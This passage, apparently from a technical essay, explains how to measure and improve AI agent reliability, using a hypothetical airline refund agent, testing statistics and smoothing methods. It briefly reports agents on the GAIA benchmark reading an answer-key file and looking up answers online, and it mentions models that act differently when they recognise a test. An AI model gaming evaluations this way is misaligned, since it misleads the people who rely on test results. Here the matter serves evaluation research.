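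Outcome consistency stayed low enough that agents often failed tasks they had already solved. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in different orders, and their use of computing resources on GAIA varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

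GPT-5.5 has almost the same accuracy as agents A and B. Its published scores fit three runs per task better than five, because 79.5 per cent is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. If each task was run three times, an outcome consistency of 0.829 means that its results varied on 5 of the 26 tasks. It would then have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time and failed 2 or 3 every time, which puts pass^3 at about 0.7 and pass@3 at about 0.9. Agent B would score 0.51 and 0.99, so GPT-5.5 is much closer to A, and an airline could hope to find many of its failures by repeating tests.

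**Robustness.** Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions lowered some models' accuracy considerably. The effect was stronger on GAIA than on τ-bench. An agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different search, while a reworded τ-bench request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls.

The good results on faults may be partly because the test was mild. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, and each retry is more likely to succeed than the last. All three retries fail in about a tenth of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the software works as written, only about 2 per cent of tool calls return an error to the agent, rather than 20 per cent. The airline should test its agent with longer failures, such as a payment system that is down for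 an hour.

**Predictability.** Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA and worsened in some of the newest models. Claude 3 Haiku's discrimination score of 0.41 on τ-bench is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

The Brier score makes this progress look larger than it is, because it rises with accuracy. An agent with accuracy a that always states a as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a). At GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 per cent, that is 0.837, and GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher, at 0.844. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, below the 0.761 it would have scored by always stating its accuracy as its confidence. An airline that wants the agent to pass doubtful cases to staff should look at discrimination first.

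**Safety.** Newer models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in about 64 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in about 6 per cent. That is a large improvement, but 6 per cent is 60 times the airline's limit for wrong refunds. (The comparison is rough, since the violations include other things, and the benchmark tasks are probably harder than an ordinary day's requests.)

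The judging model rates the harm of each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions place exposure of personal data between 6 and 8 and label that range "high", but Rabanser and colleagues convert scores above 5.5 and up to 8 into "medium", which carries half the maximum weight. Under the airline's requirement, such a disclosure is catastrophic, so the airline would have to set its own weights.

### Limits of the evidence

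Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. The team built only one agent per model for each benchmark, and different instructions or tools might change the results. They expect that a temperature of zero may overstate reliability, since developers often need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy. GPT-4o was the judge for both safety metrics, so its mistakes affect the scores.

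The benchmarks also had faults. Princeton reports that when the team checked its GAIA software, it found three ways for an agent to get the answers. A file in the agent's directory contained the answer key, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents went to websites that host copies of the questions and answers. The team closed all three before its final runs. Wrong answer keys also distort reliability scores, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident. Calibration improved markedly once the team removed the 24 faulty airline tasks.

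Pan and colleagues warn more generally that agent rankings change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge. They recommend measuring how much of the variation in scores comes from the agent, how much from the task, and how much from particular agents doing well on particular tasks. If the last share is large, a finding that one agent is more reliable may hold only for the tasks in the test, which is a real risk with 26 tasks.

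The tracker still lists the same 15 models, the newest from May 2026. The Princeton team says it had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. For the latest additions, the team reports the same pattern as before, with a clear jump in accuracy, small reliability gains on τ-bench, and no gain on GAIA for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 over their predecessors.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

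Unless they are perfectly accurate, two models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter, as agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that solved every task would be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could always state full confidence and be right. But they argue against relying on greater capability alone to make models reliable, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

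In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues think reliability would stop being a separate concern at an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent for agents that work on their own where mistakes have serious consequences. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. They acknowledge that agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect it to, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They describe both expectations as judgments.

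The refund agent's limit for wrong refunds, 1 in 1,000, is at the lower end of their range. At an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, an agent that fails at random has an outcome consistency of 0.998², or 0.996, which is almost the same score as that of an agent that always fails on the same requests. The objection is therefore right about the score at high accuracy, but the difference still matters for engineering because repeatable failures are much easier to repair. The objection also leaves out severity.

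### Errors add up over longer tasks

Accuracy on short tasks can be a poor guide to accuracy on long ones. An agent that must get all n steps of a task right, and succeeds at each with probability s, completes the task with probability s^n. At 99 per cent per step, it would complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. To complete that task 99.9 per cent of the time, it could fail on only about one step in 100,000.

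The refund agent's task is much shorter. If a refund takes ten steps and the airline allows one wrong refund in 1,000 requests, each step can fail at most about once in 10,000 attempts.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that mistakes are never repaired. Real agents sometimes notice an error message and try again. If the agent in the 100-step task repaired nine errors out of ten, each step would in effect succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, and the whole task 90 per cent. Designers can also run each step several times and use the most common answer. But an error can make later ones more likely, as when an agent misreads the fare class early and then applies the wrong rule to every leg of the trip.

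### The constant-hazard model

Few real tasks have a known number of steps, so researchers measure task length in time instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way. Both horizons refer to the time a person needs, and the agent may be much faster.

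The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of that curve. He supposes that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human time. This is the constant failure rate λ that reliability engineers use for hardware, so the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−λt). Setting it to 0.5 and to 0.8 gives the two horizons:

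T₅₀ = ln(2)/λ and T₈₀ = ln(1.25)/λ

Dividing one by the other removes λ and leaves T₈₀ = 0.32 × T₅₀. The same method gives a 99 per cent horizon of about a seventieth of T₅₀ and a 99.9 per cent horizon of about a seven-hundredth. If the model holds, we can calculate from an agent's 50 per cent horizon how short a task must be for any required reliability.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If its failure rate were constant over time, its 80 per cent horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The agent failed on short tasks much more often than a constant rate implies, given how well it did on long ones.

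### What mixed difficulty does to the test

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. One may be routine programming, and the other may depend on a badly documented tool that the agent misuses every time. Because failure rates can vary this much between tasks, a constant failure rate for each task does not produce a constant failure rate for the whole collection.

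Suppose that at every length 60 per cent of tasks are easy for the agent and 40 per cent are hard. On easy tasks its success rate halves with every 18 hours of task length, and on hard ones with every 30 minutes. With t in minutes, the average success rate is

0.6 × 2^(−t/1080) + 0.4 × 2^(−t/30)

The average success rate falls to 80 per cent for tasks of about 28 minutes and to 50 per cent for tasks of about 4 hours 46 minutes, very close to METR's two figures. Among short tasks, the hard ones cause most of the failures. At four hours, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, but its successes on easy ones keep the average up.

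The 27-minute figure is therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate. The fit only weakly supports that possibility, because a freely chosen mix of rates can match many different curves. Further data could still refute it. If the mix is the same at every task length, mixing can only push the ratio of the two horizons below 0.32, so a ratio well above that would be hard to reconcile with constant rates.

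The gap could also arise because an agent makes most of its mistakes early, for example by misunderstanding the request, and goes wrong less often later. This would flatten the curve in the same way. Repeated runs could help distinguish this explanation from mixed difficulty. If difficulty is mixed, the same tasks should fail repeatedly, as with agent A. If most mistakes come early, failures in the logs should cluster near the start of runs, even on tasks the agent often solves.

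### Horizons in 2026

Time horizons have grown quickly since those measurements. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) used a revised set of tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at 320 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, it put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates that METR's stricter 80 per cent horizon doubles about every four months. By this measure, reliability on tasks of a given length is improving fast, which contrasts with the slow progress on GAIA.

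An agent with a 16-hour horizon is not necessarily dependable on short tasks. A refund takes the airline's staff about six minutes. Under the constant-hazard model, the agent would fail on about 4 in 1,000 six-minute tasks, four times the airline's limit for wrong refunds. If its curve were as flat as the one METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.5, it would fail on nearly 5 in 100. The two estimates differ more than tenfold, and both come from tasks that have little to do with refunds, so the airline would have to measure the failure rate on its own requests.

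## How much testing a reliability claim needs

The rarer the failure must be, the more of its own requests the airline has to test. A few hundred tests can support a limit of 1 failure in 100 requests, but a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 takes millions. For failures much rarer than that, engineers have to add assumptions or find other kinds of evidence.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the refund agent handles n test requests without a failure. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate, p, may not be. If the requests are independent of one another, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

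(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. If p were above the limit, fewer than one test in twenty of this size would show no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the result to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how doctors use it, under the name "rule of three", to put an upper limit on the risk of a complication they have not yet seen.

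The airline needs about 300 tests without a failure to support its limit of 1 wrong answer in 100, and 3,000 to support its limit of 1 wrong refund in 1,000. For its limit of 1 disclosure in 1,000,000, it needs 3 million, which is 300 days of traffic. At 10 cents a test, the three sets of tests would cost $30, $300 and $300,000.

A failure during the test does not rule out the claim, but it raises the number of tests. With one failure, the airline has to find the n at which the chance of seeing no more than one failure is 5 per cent, and so on:

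| Failures seen | Tests for 1 in 1,000 | Tests for 1 in 1,000,000 | Days of traffic for 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million | 300 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million | 470 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million | 630 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 million | 1,050 |

An agent that only just meets its limit will almost always fail such a test. Even an agent whose true rate is half the limit, 1 wrong refund in 2,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of handling 3,000 requests without a wrong refund. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans tests for a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit, and controls the risks of both rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. To give the refund agent an 80 per cent chance of passing at that rate, the airline would need a test of about 19,400 requests that allows up to 12 failures.

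The airline could also accept less confidence. In *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of control policies for simulated robots, about 45 clean runs are enough to support a limit of 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. The same limit would require 59 clean runs at 95 per cent confidence.

Overlooking failures, or repeating the test until it passes, can make the bound look better than it is. If the testers, or the model that judges the logs, miss half of the wrong refunds, then 3,000 apparently clean requests support a limit of 1 in 500. If a team tries ten versions of the agent, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. A team that repairs a fault and starts again should therefore report the earlier attempts too.

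### Repeated runs carry less information

The bound assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent if some tasks are harder than others. The within-task correlation, ρ (rho), measures this dependence. It is 1 if all runs of a task end the same way, as with agent A in the earlier comparison, and 0 if every task has the same chance of success, as with agent B.

Suppose a tester runs each task m times. If a single result has variance σ², the sum of the m results has variance

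mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would estimate the average equally well. With 150 tasks, 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 3,000 runs estimate the average about as well as 286 independent runs would.

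If all 3,000 runs succeed, putting 286 into the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 95. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 1 in 180, which is still far above 1 in 1,000.

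Repeating the same tasks more times would hardly help. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs on 150 tasks gives no more information than 300 independent runs. Running 3,000 different requests once each, drawn at random from the airline's traffic, would give 3,000 independent runs. Repeats are useful for finding requests that fail only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that one small model gave unsafe responses in about 5.5 per cent of samples even at a temperature of zero.

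Measured correlations vary widely. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. The agent failed 83 every time and solved 10 every time, so only 35 had mixed results. The reported variances imply a correlation of about 0.66. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an agent's own memory, reports a correlation of 0.077 across 36 facts with ten runs each. The airline would have to measure its own correlation, which it can't do from a test without failures because the results don't vary.

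Published safety results often omit the information needed for this correction. As an example, Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the evaluation used 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts produced a response judged worse than a standard refusal, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640 sampled.

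Live records have the same problem, because their failures also come in clusters. Pan and colleagues found that monthly disengagement counts varied more than they would if disengagements were independent, about twice as much for Waymo's test cars and three times as much for Pony AI's.

### Why testing alone cannot establish ultra-high reliability

An aircraft system must run for 3 billion hours without a failure to show, under the zero-failure bound, that it meets aviation's target of at most one failure per billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years with one system, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

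In 1993, two papers argued that the methods then available could not close this gap. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered three methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Ordinary statistical testing takes too long. Reliability growth models, which project the failure rate from its decline as engineers remove faults, still require excessive testing. Running several separately written versions of a program helps only as far as the versions fail independently, an assumption that Butler and Finelli thought was in doubt.

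In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) accepted that requirements for ultrahigh dependability must be stated in numbers, but observed that there is usually no rigorous demonstration that the most critical software meets them. In 2011, they recalled that requirements of one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper.

A record without failures predicts little on its own. An assessor who starts with no view about a system's failure rate might treat every rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours would then be t/(t + s). A year without failures would therefore give only an even chance of a second such year.

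The argument concerns very high reliability, and more modest claims can be tested. Testing the Sizewell B protection system against its target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 simulated demands without a failure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but another part of the standard states that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

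The airline's limit for disclosures is in between. Testing it with three million simulated requests is feasible, but that is most of a year's messages, and the test has to be repeated for each new version of the model. A smaller test provides almost no evidence about failures this rare. Kaur measures evidence by how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than another. Suppose one agent discloses data once in a million requests and another does so half as often. A run of 3,000 requests with no disclosures is only 1.0015 times as probable with the better agent, while a run with a single disclosure is almost twice as probable with the worse one.

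When failures are common, a clean result can carry more evidence than a single failure. Kaur calculates that at failure rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much. She therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless and argues that developers should say which failure rates a test was large enough to detect.

### Mileage and crashes of driverless cars

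Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

By March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver. Even if no one had died in any crash involving its cars, the bound would be 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But less severe crashes are much more common, so Waymo's record says a good deal about those. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

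| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

The rates and percentages in the first row imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. With 3 events, the 95 per cent upper limit on the expected number is 7.8. Even at that limit, the reduction would be about 85 per cent if the human figure is right.

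The results for single cities are weaker. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. At the human rate, its 51.8 million miles in Los Angeles would have produced about 8 such crashes, so having none is strong evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Its 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have produced only 1.2, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have had none about 29 per cent of the time.

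Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods it has published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash reports come from a federal database that outsiders can check. The mileage is harder to verify, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies do not have to report miles. Waymo reports its miles voluntarily, but nobody can calculate crash rates for companies that don't.

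The human figures come from police records. Waymo excludes freeways and adjusts for the areas where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. It raises the human figure for all injuries to account for crashes that nobody reported to the police, but doesn't do this for serious or airbag crashes, which probably understates its advantage there. The human drivers include tired and drunk ones, so Waymo's advantage over a careful driver may be smaller. Waymo's miles also span years of software changes, so the average may not describe the version now on the road.

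### Getting more out of each test

Testers need fewer tests if they use what they already know or assume about how the system fails, but a wrong assumption makes the result wrong.

**Stress testing and fault injection.** Accelerated testing puts a system under heavier use or harsher conditions than normal so failures show up sooner. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds: increasing the number of task cycles, making the inputs harder, and introducing faults into the system's environment.

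Suppose the payment system is slow to reply to 1 request in 10,000, and the airline worries that the agent will then pay twice. A test of 3,000 ordinary requests would probably include no slow replies. If testers instead delay the reply in all 3,000 tests and see no double payments, they can conclude that the agent pays twice on at most about 1 slow reply in 1,000. That amounts to at most about 1 double payment in 10 million requests, which would take 30 million tests to show with ordinary requests. The calculation assumes that the airline knows how often slow replies occur and that the artificial delays resemble real ones. It covers only double payments caused by slow replies.

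In **importance sampling**, a tester can include more of the requests that seem likely to fail, then correct for this by weighting each result. The weight is that type of request's share of real traffic divided by its share of the test. Partly used tickets make up 4 per cent of the airline's requests. If they make up half of the test, each failure among them counts as 0.04/0.5, or 0.08 of a failure, and each failure among the other requests counts as 0.96/0.5, or 1.92 failures.

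If the agent fails on 2 per cent of partly used tickets and on 1 in 10,000 other requests, this design needs about 28 per cent as many tests as ordinary sampling for the same precision. But if all the failures are among the other requests, it needs almost twice as many as ordinary sampling. The gain depends on guessing correctly where failures are concentrated, and the weights require accurate traffic shares.

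**Conservative Bayesian inference.** An assessor may have reasons other than testing to trust a system, such as the quality of its design. A Bayesian calculation combines this prior belief with the test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for p, and few people could justify one. The conservative version requires only one or two statements about p and uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

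For example, the airline's engineers might be 80 per cent sure, before testing, that the agent makes at most 1 wrong refund in 10,000 requests. The least favourable distribution puts that 80 per cent at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20 per cent just above the limit of 1 in 1,000. After n clean requests, the probability that the agent meets its limit is at least

0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

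This reaches 95 per cent after about 1,730 requests, compared with 3,000 for the zero-failure bound. With a prior confidence of only 50 per cent, it would take about 3,270. For the same kind of statement about disclosures, with both rates a thousand times lower, the engineers still need 1.73 million clean requests. The method can reduce the number of tests, but ruling out very rare failures still takes many, and the result depends on how well the 80 per cent is justified.

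**Extrapolation from observed tails.** A request that passes one test may still have a small chance of failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to forecast failures in much larger samples. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour and look at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the probability that only 1 query in n reaches. They transform it into a score,

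−ln(−ln Q(n))

and assume that for rare enough queries this score rises in a straight line with ln(n). They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose 1 refund request in 100 has at least a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10 per cent chance. Between these two points −ln Q halves, so the second probability is the square root of the first. If the line continues, each further factor of ten takes the square root again. One request in 10,000, or about one a day, should then have at least a 32 per cent chance of going wrong, and 1 in 100,000 at least a 56 per cent chance.

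Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method's forecasts for the single most dangerous query were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to show that a problem is coming.

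Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one particular output directly from the model. With the refund agent, testers would have to run each request many times, because a wrong refund can happen in many ways. The method also works only if the riskiest requests in the test show some sign of the failure. If an agent always fails on one rare kind of ticket and never on anything else, the problem stays hidden until the test includes that kind of ticket. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to extend risk estimates to untested queries.

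### When test inputs do not match real use

All these calculations assume that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones, or that the tester knows how to correct for the difference. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and users may put it to new uses, but their experiments cover neither. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives limits on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task, warns that its guarantees depend on assumptions about how results carry over, and that audits do not test those assumptions. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would violate the assumption that results carry over, even if the test and real requests were identical.

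Kaur found that two widely used safety benchmarks differ greatly from 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks had a text similarity of about 0.18 to one another, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. She notes that this shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but she knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

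More tests from the wrong distribution do not help. Let s be the share of live requests of a kind that never appeared in the test, and b the upper limit that the test supports for all the others. The agent might fail on every request of the new kind, so the most that the airline can claim is

p ≤ (1 − s) × b + s

Suppose the airline introduces a fare class that accounts for 2 per cent of requests. After 3 million clean tests on the old fares, b is 1 in 1,000,000, but the limit on p is still about 2 per cent, which is 20 times the rate of wrong refunds the airline allows. Another 3 million tests on the old fares would leave that limit almost unchanged. The airline has to test the new fare class separately or send those requests to staff.

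## Making the model's own behaviour steadier

When tests show that the refund agent falls outside its limits, its engineers can change the model or build checks around it. Changes to the model can reduce variation between runs, make its output less sensitive to small differences in the input, or help the agent recognise requests it is likely to get wrong. Improving one of these may not improve the others.

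### Temperature

A language model calculates a score, z, for each possible next word or word fragment. The software then makes each one's probability proportional to

exp(z/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.8 and "refuse" 0.2, which is odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so "approve" rises to 0.94. Doubling it takes the square root, and "approve" falls to 0.67. At temperature zero, the software always picks the word with the highest score.

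A low temperature makes wrong answers as steady as right ones. Suppose the agent decides each refund with one of those two words, and the correct word has a probability of 0.95 on nine-tenths of requests and 0.4 on the rest. At T = 1 the agent is right 89.5 per cent of the time. At temperature zero it is always right on the first group and always wrong on the second, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. Accuracy barely changes, but customers in the second group no longer have a 40 per cent chance of a correct answer. The agent now behaves like agent A in the earlier comparison, and engineers can find its failures by running each request once.

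### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A model at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same request, even though in theory it should always give the same one. Horace He explains why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

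Horace He attributes variation in a language model's answers to the same request to the other requests the server is handling. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums among the cores of a graphics processor. The same request can therefore produce slightly different word scores at a busy time and a quiet one. If two words are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Engineers often blame the unpredictable order in which the cores may finish their work. He rejects this explanation because no step in producing an answer normally depends on which core finishes first, and the same batch of requests always gives the same output.

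Horace He sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero from a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 word fragments. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but if the refund agent had a near tie between "approve" and "refuse", the same variation could change its decision.

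The remedy is to divide the sums in the same way whatever the batch size. In one operation, the software always splits 1,000 numbers into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after one component was improved, although Horace He had made little effort to optimise the code.

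*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) introduces LayerCast, which reduces the rounding errors themselves by doing all calculations in 32 bits. It stores the model's parameters as 16-bit numbers to save memory. Smaller rounding errors should change the winner of a near tie less often.

Determinism helps engineers most when they investigate a failure, because they can replay it exactly. A deterministic model is only guaranteed to repeat its output when the input, hardware and software are all the same, and customers rarely send identical messages. An airline that rents its model from a supplier would need the supplier to make the model deterministic.

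### Training on altered inputs

A deterministic agent may still treat two wordings of the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". They found in tests that such rewording can lower a model's accuracy considerably.

In data augmentation, engineers add altered copies of the training examples and keep the original answers. The airline could add typos, abbreviations and new phrasings to past refund messages. Making the copies takes little work, but someone has to check that each one still means the same thing. "I couldn't fly" and "I didn't fly" differ by only one word, but different fare rules may apply to them. Augmentation helps mainly with the kinds of change the engineers thought of.

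Adversarial training searches for the most damaging changes to the input instead of using random ones. For an image classifier, the software calculates which tiny change to the pixels would increase the model's error fastest, then applies that change. It repeats this process, scaling back the total change whenever it exceeds a set limit. The model then trains on the resulting image with its correct label. Because this search runs throughout training, it multiplies the amount of computation needed.

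In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) called adversarial training the most successful defence of its kind at the time. But they warned that testing such a defence can show only that a particular attack failed, and that stronger attacks had later broken many similar defences. They also cited evidence that networks trained to resist attacks tend to be less accurate on ordinary images.

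### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a certain size. Suppose the airline uses an image classifier to recognise medical certificates among the photographs that customers attach. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The procedure has three steps:

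1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 more. From the share that get this label, calculate a lower limit, p_A, on its true probability, with 99.9 per cent confidence.
3. If p_A is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the label with a certified radius, R. No change to the photograph smaller than R can alter the label.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

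where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other label. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Using 1 − p_A for p_B simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Cohen and colleagues derive this by considering the worst classifier that gives the label to a share p_A of the noisy copies. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image a distance d, this classifier gives the label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) of the moved image's noisy copies. That share stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well.

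With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a distance of 1 could mean changing one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each or a thousand by 8 each.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly with at least the required radius.

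| Noise, σ | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

In 2019, no other certified defence had worked on images of this size, but the guaranteed radius is hard to increase. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p_A stays below 1, just as a test without failures cannot prove that the failure rate is zero. This limits the radius to about 4σ. A larger radius requires either more noise, which makes the photograph harder to classify, or far more copies. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), increasing σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on a set of small images raised the average radius among correctly classified images from 0.34 to only 1.80.

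Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At that speed, certifying the airline's hundred or so daily bereavement and medical claims would take about three hours. A prediction without a certificate, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12 per cent of photographs.

The certificate guarantees that the label will not change, but the label may be wrong. It covers only small pixel changes, so a photograph taken from another angle or in poor light may fall far outside it. An attacker can also move an image close to the boundary and force the classifier to abstain, which makes more work for the airline's staff. The certificate doesn't carry over directly to customers' messages, because one can't add normally distributed noise to a sentence. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a message's meaning, even though replacing every word can leave the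 meaning the same.

### Handing over the doubtful requests

An agent that will always make some mistakes can still pass the riskiest requests to staff. In selective prediction, the agent acts when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Suppose a day's requests look like this:

| Agent's confidence | Requests | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| High | 9,000 | 8 |
| Medium | 600 | 12 |
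| Low | 400 | 20 |

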